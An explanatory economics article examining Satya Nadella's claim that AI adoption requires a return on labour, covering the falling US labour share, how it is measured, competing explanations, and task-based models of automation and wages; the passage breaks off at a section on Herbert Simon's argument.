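# Return on labour and return on capital as a limit on the automation of knowledge work by AI

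## What does it mean to say that AI needs a return on labour?

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that a democratic society "can't just have a return on capital and no return on labor". He added that if people stop earning a return on their work, that becomes "another rate limiter" on the deployment of artificial intelligence. The remark connects how income divides between workers and owners of capital with how fast a new technology spreads. It bears most directly on knowledge work, which is paid work whose main product is information, judgment or communication. AI systems that read, write and code can now do many of the tasks of knowledge workers such as programmers, accountants, lawyers, designers and customer support staff.

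Nadella made the remark in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in the interview, he had dismissed companies' announcements about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can) as "benchmark hacking". His own test was whether the world economy grew at 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the developed world. Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, reasoned that such growth would mean tens of trillions of dollars in new value, while all the wages in the world come to around $60 trillion. AI could therefore hardly deliver that growth without automating labour, or at least supplementing it on a very large scale.

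Nadella answered by citing the economist David Autor, who studies technology and jobs, and a figure of 60 per cent that "has to be revalued". He broke off before saying what the figure measured, but he seems to have meant labour's share of income. He expected what people pay for to change. Work that commands a high price today may become a commodity, and other work, such as helping a patient through physical therapy, may gain in value. Later in the interview he argued that whenever machines take over one layer of mental work, a new layer appears above it, which has been true of office work since the spreadsheet. Patel objected that horses are still good for some terrain and yet nobody employs millions of them. Nadella replied that mental work as we now understand it is one narrow part of what people can do, and that people have valued it for only 200 years. No new layer of work appeared for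 horses, and the exchange doesn't settle whether people will be more like them or like office workers after the spreadsheet.

Nadella called the need for a return on labour "another" rate limiter. A rate limiter caps the speed of a process without stopping it, and he had already named a bigger one, the law. Somebody has to be liable for what an AI system does, and in his view no society will let a person get away with saying "AI did that". He also attributed slow adoption to the difficulty of changing how offices work, which he compared with manufacturers' adoption of lean production. In one conversation, then, he gave three reasons why AI might spread slowly, and only one of them concerns who gains. Slow adoption alone is therefore poor evidence that workers' lack of a share in the gains is the cause.

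### Social permission and token capital

Eleven months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Nadella said AI companies would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy if their products did not improve health, education, public services and the competitiveness of firms large and small. He had used the phrase with Patel about AI systems that cause harm, and at Davos he extended it to systems that do too little good. The full Davos exchange is in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026).

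Laurence Fink of the investment firm BlackRock, who interviewed Nadella at Davos, asked him, "Does surplus mean fewer workers?" Fink immediately went on to ask how AI would spread across countries and companies, and Nadella answered that question without directly addressing the one about workers. He said that AI would prove to be a bubble unless its benefits were "much more evenly spread", and that one sign of a bubble would be if people talked only about the technology firms. His reason was commercial, since about half of Microsoft's capital spending goes outside the United States and customers there will buy AI only if it creates a surplus where they live. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) framed the remark as a warning about use beyond big technology companies and rich countries. The warning concerns how benefits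 are shared between technology firms and everybody else, so an economy could pass the bubble test with profits rising in banking, medicine and manufacturing while workers in those industries gained nothing.

In June 2026 Nadella set out a fuller theory. "If the future of the firm is human capital and token capital," he told the hosts of a New York Times podcast, he wanted every company's balance sheet to have both; Roose and Newton (2026), in *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy*, also drew from him the view that impressive models in an economy growing at 2 per cent are "not going to end well". Two days later he published an essay on his personal blog, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", whose opening Climateer Investing's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) carries. Human capital, as he defines it there, is the knowledge, judgment, relationships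 and ingenuity of a firm's people. Token capital is the AI capability that the firm builds and owns. (A token is a small chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that AI models process and that sellers charge for.)

The two are supposed to reinforce each other. Staff work with AI systems that record how the work went, the firm trains and tests its AI on those records, and the improved systems help staff do better work. A firm that has built this loop should be able to replace the underlying model with a competing one and keep what it has learned. Nadella contrasts this with a future in which a few models absorb every company's expertise and sell it back. The political economy "will simply not tolerate it", he writes, and there is "no societal permission" for an AI future that hollows out entire industries. He cites as a precedent the first phase of globalisation, when national income figures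 looked fine while outsourcing emptied industrial towns.

Nadella runs a company that sells AI to employers, and his argument suits its business. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*, points out that Microsoft would like to be the platform on which firms store, govern and test the knowledge that Nadella advises them to keep. Waters adds that an ecosystem can also concentrate power in the cloud provider or the maker of the office software. A commercial motive does not make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why the injured parties in the essay are firms and industries.

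Workers have a less certain place in Nadella's argument. Token capital belongs to the company. An accountant whose judgments train the firm's system adds to the firm's assets, but Nadella gives no reason in the essay's opening why the accountant's pay should rise. He insists that human capital becomes more valuable as token capital grows, but workers can become more valuable to an employer without being paid more. He also grants in the same passage that a firm can offload "a task, or even a job". A company could follow his advice fully and still pay a smaller share of its income in wages than before.

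Nadella warned that same June that the public would not put up with talk of eliminating jobs, according to Revell's *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (2026). In November 2026, at a discussion after a Microsoft conference, he asked what becomes of a firm if "all of human capital collapses into token capital". He said nobody in a democracy can win an election "if there's only capital and there's no labor". Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes these remarks from a report in The Verge. They are close to what he told Patel, except that voters now impose the limit.

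### Labour share, return on labour and return on capital

Three quantities run together in this kind of talk. The labour share is the part of an economy's or a sector's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits:

labour share = (wages + benefits) ÷ total income

The return on labour is what a person earns by working, measured as real (inflation-adjusted) pay per hour. The return on capital is what owners earn on their investments in machines, software, buildings and firms, measured as an annual rate.

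Suppose a worker produces 100 units of output a year, and the labour share is 60 per cent. The worker gets 60 and the owners get 40. AI then raises output per worker to 140 for the same hours, and the labour share falls to 50 per cent.

| Per worker | Before AI | After AI, labour share falls to 50% | After AI, labour share stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Pay | 60 | 70 | 84 |
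| Capital income | 40 | 70 | 56 |

Pay has gone up by a sixth and capital income by three quarters. Of the 40 extra units, workers receive 10, so the pass-through (the fraction of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay) is one quarter. These workers are better off than before, but they receive 14 units less than they would if the labour share had held. Their pay would fall only if the labour share dropped below 60/140, or about 43 per cent.

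Capital income is also different from the return on capital. If the owners had 400 invested per worker at the start, their income of 40 was a return of 10 per cent a year. If the AI systems raised the investment to 700, the new income of 70 is still a 10 per cent return. Owners as a group can therefore receive a much larger share of income without any of them earning a higher rate of return.

Averages per worker leave out people who no longer have work. Imagine that a firm pays ten workers 60 each and cannot sell more than the 1,000 units they produce. If output per worker rises from 100 to 140 units, the firm needs only about seven of them. If it pays those seven 70 each, pay per worker rises by a sixth, but the wage bill falls from 600 to 490 and three people lose their jobs there.

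This is why the claim "no return on labor" is hard to test as worded. Read literally, it describes a labour share of zero, which no economy is near. In the example, the return on labour rises while the labour share falls, so someone who thinks the return governs adoption will expect the opposite of someone who thinks the share does.

### How unshared gains could slow adoption

An adoption stall occurs when the use of AI spreads more slowly, or stays shallower, than its abilities and price would lead one to expect. Use can therefore be growing quickly and still be in a stall. *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet is a challenge* (Angelo, 2026) cites a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, published around the time of the Davos meeting. Only 10 to 12 per cent reported benefits from AI in revenue or costs, and 56 per cent reported getting nothing from it. A stall would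 look like this from outside, but PwC's chairman, Mohamed Kande, blamed poor groundwork and execution, not workers' share of the gains.

Unshared gains could produce a stall through four channels: prices, spending, cooperation and politics.

The price channel works through wages. If AI takes over tasks and the people who did them compete for the remaining jobs, pay falls, and a firm then saves less by replacing the next person. Automation should slow most where wages have fallen furthest, provided they fall fast enough to keep up with the price of AI. Nadella said at Davos that this price was halving every three months, which would cut it to one sixteenth in a year.

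The spending channel depends on workers also being customers. A firm that lays workers off saves their wages, but those workers then buy less from other firms. If enough firms do this at once, sales may fall until further automation is no longer profitable. Evidence of this would be weak consumer spending followed by cuts in AI investment, even at firms whose AI works well.

Staff cooperation matters because much of what staff know is not written down, such as which client needs a phone call or which number in the monthly report nobody trusts. People who expect cooperation to lead to layoffs or higher targets may keep this knowledge to themselves or use the new tools half-heartedly. Among firms with the same software, adoption should therefore go deeper where staff have reason to think they will share in the gains.

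Voters can limit automation through a political channel, by electing governments that tax or restrict it and by opposing new data centres near their homes. If this channel operates, the limits should appear in laws, permits and election results, and should be stronger where governments answer to voters.

These channels respond to different things. In the worked example, if everyone keeps their job, pay rises by a sixth, and the price channel pushes firms towards more automation because labour is more expensive. In the firm that lets three people go, the wage bill shrinks and the spending channel takes effect. Cooperation and politics depend on what people expect, so they could slow adoption before anyone's pay changes.

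### A duty, a forecast and a piece of advice

"You can't have a return on capital and no return on labour" may mean that a society must not allow this to happen. This is a moral claim, and Nadella's words about "dignity in work" fit this reading. Figures on adoption cannot refute it, because if AI spread at full speed while wages stood still, a person who held this view would have more reason to object.

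The claim that AI needs a return on labour may also be a prediction that adoption will stall if workers do not share in the gains. This prediction could be false. Owners could take nearly all of the gain while firms automate as fast as they can, even if many people would consider that a bad outcome. Confusing the prediction with the judgement that the outcome would be bad matters in practice. Someone who is sure that unshared gains will bring AI to a halt has less reason to try to share them, because they expect the problem to limit itself.

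The words may instead be advice to managers that they will get more out of AI if they redesign the work and bring their people along. Angelo reported the Davos remarks this way, as a challenge to large companies. The advice could be good even if the prediction is wrong, because a single firm might profit from sharing gains in an economy that would have automated anyway. Conversely, unshared gains might slow AI across a whole society without giving any one company a reason to hold back, because each company keeps the savings from its own smaller teams and bears only a small part of the lost spending or public anger.

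Microsoft's conduct can be read in that last way. In October 2026 it offered voluntary exit packages to about 60,000 employees, roughly a quarter of its workforce, though it expected fewer than 3,000 to accept. Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*, describes how Nadella presented a team of 11 developers as a model for much of the company. The developers direct AI agents that do most of the building. Nadella said he wanted all of Microsoft's 200,000 people to flourish, and even wanted their number to grow. Asked whether the buyouts could give way to layoffs driven by AI, he said he wished he could promise it would "all be the same", but he could not.

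## Has labour's share of income fallen because of AI?

Labour's share of income in the United States is at its lowest since the official series began in 1947, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The share fell from 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026), and to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

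Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent, so labour's share of income fell. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by Jared Bernstein (writing as econjared), gives the change in the share as pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. This implies a fall of 1.7 per cent, or about 0.9 percentage points on a share of 54 per cent. The published share fell slightly more, from the 53.8 per cent that Fortune (2026) reported for the third quarter of 2025. The rule is only approximate because the Bureau uses different price indices for pay and output.

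Small quarterly changes in labour's share mean little because later revisions can be larger. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a record low of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, using the Bureau's preliminary estimate, which the Bureau later cut to 53.7. That revision is four times the size of the drop between the second and third quarters.

### What the figure measures

The Bureau's figure covers nonfarm business, about three quarters of the economy, and leaves out farms, government, non-profit bodies and private households. Crosby therefore mislabels it as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), as does Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, as a share of national income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income for the whole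 economy. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained in 2017 how they calculate the headline labour share. They add employees' wages and benefits to an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working, then divide the total by the sector's gross value added, which is what firms produce minus the materials and services they buy from other firms. The result can mislead in four ways.

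The first problem is how to divide the income of the self-employed between labour and capital. A plumber who owns a van has a single income that includes both pay for work and a return on the van. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees and counts the rest of their income as capital income. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this method gave them more labour income than their total income, which implies that they were losing money on their capital. Some of the later fall in labour's share therefore came only from this overestimate shrinking. A 2016 Bureau summary of work by the economist Roc Armenter attributes between a third and a half of the drop in the headline share to this effect.

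Depreciation also distorts the measure. Part of what firms produce only replaces worn-out equipment, so nobody can spend it, yet it counts as output. Computers and software wear out or go out of date faster than buildings. As firms buy more of them, depreciation makes up more of output, and labour's share falls even if owners are no better off.

The measured labour share also depends on how statisticians treat software. Suppose a firm sells 100 units' worth of goods and pays its staff 60, of which 10 goes to programmers writing software for the firm's own use. If statisticians treat that software as a running cost, output is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent. If they treat it as an investment, the software counts as output too, so total output is 110 and the labour share falls to under 55 per cent, even though pay is unchanged. US statisticians began treating software as an investment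 in 1999, and research and development in 2013.

The remaining problem is taxes on production, such as sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs. They are part of the value of output, but the money goes to the government rather than to workers or owners. A rise in tariffs therefore automatically lowers the labour share.

Correcting for some of these things changes the level of labour's share a great deal. The economist Justin Wolfers subtracts depreciation from output in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, subtract both depreciation and taxes in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, and use the income accounts for the whole economy.

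| Measure of the US labour share, 2026 | Level | Compared with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Headline (nonfarm business, before depreciation and taxes) | 52.8% in the second quarter | Lowest since 1947 |
| Employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 50.4% in the second quarter | On course for the lowest year since 1929 |
| Headline with depreciation subtracted (Wolfers) | 64.3% | Historically low |
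| Employees' pay and benefits as a share of income after depreciation and taxes (DiSalvo and York) | 68.3% in the second quarter | About 69% in the late 1940s, 75% in the 1970s |

DiSalvo and York conclude that labour's share has returned to about its early post-war level and is not at an unprecedented low. Their own figures weaken the comparison, though, because employees receive about the same share of net income as in 1948 but far more of the rest now goes to owners. In the late 1940s about 18 per cent of net income went to the self-employed, many of them farmers, and much of that was a return on their own work. The self-employed now receive about 9 per cent. Over the same period profits, interest and rent, which plainly belong to capital, rose from about 13 per cent to 22.6 per cent, and more than half of the rise has come since 2000.

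### Tariffs, rent and retained profits

The economist Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that AI has not yet lowered labour's share. He starts from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative price changes. If it equals 1, cheaper capital leaves the labour share unchanged, because firms buy more capital in exact proportion to the fall in its price. AI agents, he reasons, are near-perfect substitutes for some workers and are getting cheaper fast, so their adoption should push the elasticity above 1 and lower the labour share, which is why he calls a falling share the "surefire marker" of AI agents at work.

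Prakken then takes taxes on production out of the Bureau's measure, mainly because tariff revenue has surged. On the corrected series, labour's share fell from about 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall between ChatGPT's release and the first quarter of 2026, when his data end.

The correction is sound for his purpose, because a tariff is not a payment to the owner of an AI system. DiSalvo and York independently make the same point. But the correction may not explain what has happened since, when the headline share fell by another full percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026. To cancel that fall, taxes on production would have had to rise by about 1.7 per cent of the sector's output, or roughly $400 billion a year. Higher profits are a more obvious candidate. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter alone,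 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose 18.7 per cent over the year to the third quarter.

The labour share is also a less certain marker than Prakken suggests. AI could spread widely without lowering it if the people displaced moved into other well-paid work. The share can also fall without AI, as it did for two decades before 2022. Prakken acknowledges that effects in a few vulnerable sectors may not show up in the total.

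In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), Trelysa Long of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that any share of income that wages lose need not go to shareholders. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent, while dividends and interest grew by only 52 per cent. Taxes on production grew by 87 per cent, and rental income, which includes the notional rent that homeowners pay themselves, grew by 92 per cent. After-tax corporate profits grew by 113 per cent, but most of the increase stayed inside companies, which can reinvest it.

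Profits account for several times as much of the shift in income since 2015 as taxes on production do, once the size of each is considered as well as its growth. Long cites a chart that puts after-tax profits at 12.4 per cent of GDP. Had profits grown only as fast as wages since 2015, they would be about 9.8 per cent, so owners gained some two and a half points of GDP. The same calculation for taxes on production, which DiSalvo and York put at 7 per cent of gross domestic income, gives about 0.7 of a point. Retained profits are included because shareholders own the company that holds them. Long is right that this money may finance useful investment, but it is still the owners' income. Owners also seem to be earning a higher rate of return. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital at non-financial companies is above its historical norm and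 stepped up after the pandemic.

### Explanations of the long decline

Most of the fall in labour's share of income has come since about 2000. The Bureau's economists found that the share fell by only about two percentage points between 1947 and the turn of the century, then dropped below 60 per cent for the first time in 2005. Economists have offered at least five explanations for the decline.

One proposed cause of the fall in labour's share is cheaper capital goods. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman examined more than 50 countries and concluded in 2014 that falling prices of investment goods, especially computers, caused about half of the global decline. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. If the price of capital halves relative to wages, for example, labour's share falls only if firms more than double the capital they use per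 worker.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital used per worker | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.7 times as much | 64% |
| 1 | twice as much | 60% |
| 1.25 (close to Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate) | 2.4 times as much | 56% |

The economist Robert Lawrence disputes that capital readily replaces labour. He argues that the two are complements (an elasticity of substitution below 1), and that technology has raised the effective amount of work each person does so quickly that capital has not kept up. Both accounts fit a falling share, but they imply opposite effects of cheap AI on labour's share. The timing is also a problem, since computers were getting cheaper long before the US share turned down.

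David Autor, whom Nadella cited in his interview with Patel, and four co-authors proposed in 2020 that labour's share had fallen because a few dominant firms with low labour shares had gained market share. If a local restaurant business pays 70 per cent of its value added in wages and a chain of equal size pays 40 per cent, the industry average is 55 per cent. If the chain then grows to 80 per cent of the market, the average falls to 46 per cent, although neither business has cut anyone's pay. Wolfers describes similar findings by Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo for manufacturing and retail, where technology let large firms automate and expand.

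Restrepo also worked with Daron Acemoglu on the theory of automation that most economists now use. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises the theory's two opposing forces. Machines displace workers from tasks, which reduces demand for labour, while higher output and new tasks increase it. Labour's share falls when displacement outpaces the creation of new tasks. In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo dated this imbalance in the United States to the late 1980s, with manufacturing hit hardest.

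Others blame workers' weaker bargaining power. Unions have shrunk, and Wolfers notes that an employer's threat to move a factory abroad can hold down wages even if the factory never moves. As evidence, Bernstein notes that labour's share used to recover when unemployment was low, because workers could then press for higher pay, but has lately kept falling despite low unemployment. But union membership had been shrinking for decades before 2000, while labour's share held fairly steady.

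The last explanation is measurement. Changes to tax law in 1986 encouraged many American firms to become "pass-throughs", whose profits go onto the owners' personal tax returns. A doctor who owns a practice can then report as profit what would once have been salary. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributed a third of the decline in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to this relabelling. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that counting software, research and other intellectual property as investment explains the entire fall in the US labour share.

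Added together, these estimates explain more than twice the actual decline. They attribute half of it to cheaper capital, a third to relabelled profits, a third to a half to the treatment of the self-employed and all of it to intellectual property, and that is before counting automation, dominant firms or unions. The studies cover different periods and sectors, so the fractions are not strictly comparable, but that can't be the only reason for such a large excess. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, surveyed this literature and concluded that it explains the decline "many times over".

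They particularly stress the pitfalls of cross-sectional data, which compare industries, firms or places at one time. Suppose that labour's share fell by five points in industries that bought many robots and by two in industries that bought few. If the two groups differed in no other way, robots caused the three-point gap. But the gap does not show how much of the two-point fall common to both groups also came from robots, or whether displaced workers raised labour's share elsewhere. The industries usually differ in other ways too. Those that automate most also tend to have the largest firms, the most software and the most exposure to imports, so each study can attribute to its chosen cause effects that came from the others.

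*Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a September 2026 estimate by the Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala. He attributes about 40 per cent of the 7.5-point decline in labour's share since the 1990s to measurement: relabelled profits, faster depreciation, and stock awards that the Bureau counts only when they vest or workers exercise them. He considers the other 4.5 points real and traces them to higher price mark-ups, automation and weaker bargaining power. This seems a reasonable middle estimate, but one bank's analysis cannot settle a dispute that the academic literature has left open.

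### AI's part so far

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the record low in US workers' share of income largely predates AI. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, he told Roytburg (2026) that the productivity gains behind it came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. He thinks AI has so far concentrated the gains further in a few firms.

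The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) reaches a compatible result by looking at the business cycle. It puts the labour share 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level and finds that its path resembled those after recessions before 2000, when the share jumped, fell back and then flattened out. It also splits the fall in the payroll share between 2019 and 2024 into changes inside 14 broad sectors and movements of output between them, and finds that the whole fall came from inside the sectors, as it had in the two previous recessions. That fits a general squeeze on pay, but it also fits the dominant-firm explanation, because a chain that displaces a local restaurant changes the share inside one sector.

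The New York Fed's work does not cover the latest drop. The headline share fell by 1.9 points in the five quarters from the second quarter of 2025, when Fortune reported it at 54.6 per cent, to the third quarter of 2026. Over the previous 25 years it fell by an average of less than 0.4 of a point a year. The recent fall could be an early effect of AI, but it could also be due to tariffs or ordinary volatility, since the share also fell by 1.9 points during the brief recession of 2001. The recent fall is unusual because it came without a recession.

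Hardly any studies that compare heavy and light users of AI measure labour's share of income. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) ranks 198 US industries by the proportion of their staff who were AI specialists in 2016, a good predictor of which sectors use AI now. It tests whether jobs that consist mostly of carrying out tasks, rather than judging the results, shrank faster in the industries that had adopted more AI, and finds a difference close to zero between 2022 and 2025. This is evidence about employment, not income, and it leaves out any change that happened in every industry at once. The study also finds a correlation of 0.92 across sectors between the use of AI and the use of cloud computing. The effect of AI is therefore hard to isolate, because a sector whose labour share fell after it adopted AI would nearly always have bought a great deal of other software too.

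Evidence from individual firms is thinner still. Ramp, which handles business spending, can see what its customers pay for AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, its researcher Ryan Stevens (2026) set out to compare that with what they spend on labour, and described the existing evidence on the question as limited.

The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from Europe. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, followed 273 regions, including those of the UK, from 2000 to 2017. Labour's share drifted down over those years, apart from a temporary rise during the financial crisis, though some regions gained while others in the same country lost. The authors counted each region's AI patents per worker and controlled for other patents, investment, research spending and productivity. Each doubling of AI patents went with a fall in the labour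 share of between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent. Overall, they estimate that AI took between 0.09 and 0.31 percentage points off an average share of 52 per cent. (That average counts only employees' pay, so its closeness to the US headline figure is a coincidence.)

The effect is tiny compared with the 11 points that the US headline share has lost since 2000. The data also end five years before ChatGPT, and the patents cover different technologies, such as image recognition and recommendation systems. Patents record where people invent AI, which is often not where firms use it, so an accountancy firm that buys its software from another region would not appear in the data. The results are still relevant to knowledge work, because the share going to people with high or medium levels of education fell most, through lower pay rather than fewer jobs. In the United States, by contrast, the Stanford Digital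 Economy Lab (2026) finds that the adjustment to generative AI has so far come mainly through employment and much less through base pay.

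## Does automation lower pay, and do lower wages slow automation?

Automation can lower both pay and labour's share of income, or it can raise pay while labour's share falls, as in the earlier example where output per worker rose from 100 to 140. The price channel can slow automation only if pay falls.

### Tasks, machines and people

A contract or a tax return takes many tasks to produce. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) rank tasks by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do the tasks below a cut-off, where they are cheaper, and people do the rest. Automation raises the cut-off, so machines do more of the tasks.

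Suppose a law firm's standard case involves ten tasks, each of which takes a person one hour at $60. Machines could do the tasks for $10, $20, $30, $40, $50, $70, $90, $120, $160 and $250. The firm gives the first five to machines and the rest to people, so a case costs $150 in machines and $300 in wages. Then a new AI system cuts the machine cost of the sixth task to $20 and of the seventh to $30, and the firm moves both to machines. A case now costs $200 in machines and $180 in wages, so labour's share of the cost drops from 67 to 47 per cent.

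The firm's staff have lost two hours of paid work per case, which economists call the displacement effect. Each case also costs $70 less, and somebody will spend that saving and create demand for other work, which is the productivity effect. If the firm passes the whole saving on, clients pay 16 per cent less, but the firm would need two thirds more cases to keep its staff as busy as before.

Restrepo (2023) explains in *Automation*, a review of the research, that a single firm's headcount is a poor guide to automation's effect on workers in general. A firm that automates may win customers from its rivals and hire more people, while the rivals cut even more jobs. Conversely, the law firm may shrink while its clients spend their $70 on something that people elsewhere are paid to make.

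New tasks offset displacement more directly. For example, somebody may have to check the AI system's drafts, or advise clients on a kind of contract that used to be too expensive to write. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, find that new tasks always raise the demand for labour and its share of income.

According to Restrepo's review, automation lowers the real wage of the group whose tasks it takes over only if those workers find it hard to move to other tasks and the savings are small. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology with small savings "so-so". If software does a $60 task for $58, a worker loses the pay for it and everybody else gains $2. If it does the task for $5, there is $55 to spend on other things, and people will make some of them.

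The evidence on industrial robots fits the theory fairly well. In research that Restrepo reviews, when a US industry went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, its output (value added) rose by 12.5 per cent, employment fell by about 6 per cent and labour's share of income fell by five percentage points. He also cites an estimate that automation has raised the general level of US wages by only 6 per cent since 1980.

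### When the labour share falls and when pay falls

AI can also become cheaper or better at tasks that machines already do, and firms then use more of it. This lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1, but it lowers pay only if the elasticity is higher still.

Suppose that buildings and ordinary equipment receive a third of an economy's income, people receive 60 per cent, and AI systems receive the remaining 7 or so. AI expands until people and AI together do 20 per cent more work. If the stock of buildings and equipment stays the same, then

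wage = constant × (total work)^(1/σ − 1/3)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. The harder it is to replace people with AI, the more valuable each hour of their work becomes as AI expands, which is the 1/σ. But more work now has to share the same buildings and equipment, which is the 1/3 that counts against wages. Pay falls only if σ is above 3.

| Elasticity between people and AI | Labour share (60% before) | Pay if other capital is fixed | Pay if other capital grows in step |
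|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 64% | +20% | +28% |
| 1.25 | 58% | +9% | +16% |
| 6 | 52% | −3% | +3% |

At an elasticity of 1.25, workers' share of income falls but their pay rises. At an elasticity of 6, both fall unless investors add enough buildings and equipment to keep up.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reaches a similar answer with a larger model, which treats AI as a separate kind of capital and lets households decide how much to save and how many children to have. In this model, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds a threshold, which Yango places well above the usual estimates. The weak point is that those estimates mostly describe older machines. If AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for some workers, as Joel Prakken of Haver Analytics argues, the elasticity for those workers could be far above the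 threshold.

Prakken infers from a falling labour share that the elasticity is above 1. Restrepo shows that this doesn't follow when machines take over new tasks, because moving work from people to machines lowers a firm's labour share whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

### A labour share that maximises wages

David Autor, the economist whom Nadella cited to Patel, argues with Kausik in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) that a falling labour share can be good for pay. The hourly wage is by definition labour's share of income multiplied by output per hour. When machines do more of the work, labour's share may fall while output per hour rises. The wage is highest at the point where a further small fall in the share would lower it by as much as the extra output would raise it.

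In symbols, with w for the wage, λ for the labour share, k for capital per hour worked and y for output per hour,

w = λ × y(k, λ)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to λ gives

1/λ + ∂ln y/∂λ = 0

at the best labour share. The first term is the direct gain from a larger share, and the second is the output lost by using less automated methods. Under constant returns to scale (doubling both capital and labour doubles output), the solution depends only on k.

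The simplest example is the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which y = k^(1 − λ). If each hour of work has $100 of capital behind it, the wage rises and then falls as the labour share drops:

| Labour share | Output per hour | Wage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6.31 | $3.79 |
| 50% | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| 30% | $25.12 | $7.54 |
| 22% | $36.31 | $7.99 |
| 10% | $63.10 | $6.31 |

In a country where labour receives 60 per cent of income, more automation would raise wages until labour's share fell to about 22 per cent.

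Autor and Kausik estimate a more flexible version for the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and conclude that labour's share is above the best level in all twelve. In the United States, a 1 per cent lower labour share (59.4 instead of 60, for instance) goes with a 2.4 per cent higher wage. They estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, they estimate that a slight rise in the share between 1995 and 2021 reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

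The result assumes competition. Autor and Kausik point out that if the labour share falls because firms have gained the power to charge more or pay less, output does not rise to compensate and wages fall. This matters for the US record because Goldman Sachs traces part of the real decline in the US labour share since the 1990s to higher price mark-ups. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune that in the second quarter of 2026 real pay was flat or slightly down, while profit margins reached a record 14.9 per cent of GDP. One quarter is little evidence either way, but this is not what we would expect if the US were on the side of Autor and Kausik's curve where a falling labour share raises wages.

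The calculation also holds capital per hour fixed. In the table, cutting the labour share from 60 to 50 per cent doubles the return on capital, from 2.5 to 5 per cent a year. Investors would normally respond by adding capital, which would raise wages further. If a shortage of chips or electricity prevented this, owners would keep the higher return.

A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on the unit used to measure capital. In the Cobb–Douglas example the best labour share is 1 ÷ ln k, which is 22 per cent when k is 100 dollars. If the same capital is counted in cents, k becomes 10,000 and the best share falls to 11 per cent, though the economy is the same. If it is counted in thousands of dollars, k is 0.1, whose logarithm is negative, so wages are highest when labour receives everything. The formula assumes that methods with different labour shares all produce the same output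 when each hour of work has exactly one unit of capital, and that assumption means something different in each unit. Autor and Kausik's fuller equation uses the same logarithm, with capital in dollars or euros per hour. Their theorem holds for any given set of production methods, but the claim that twelve countries are above the best share is much less secure.

### Why cheap capital protects average pay

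An older argument supports a similar conclusion without estimating a best labour share. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces it to Herbert Simon's 1965 book on automation.

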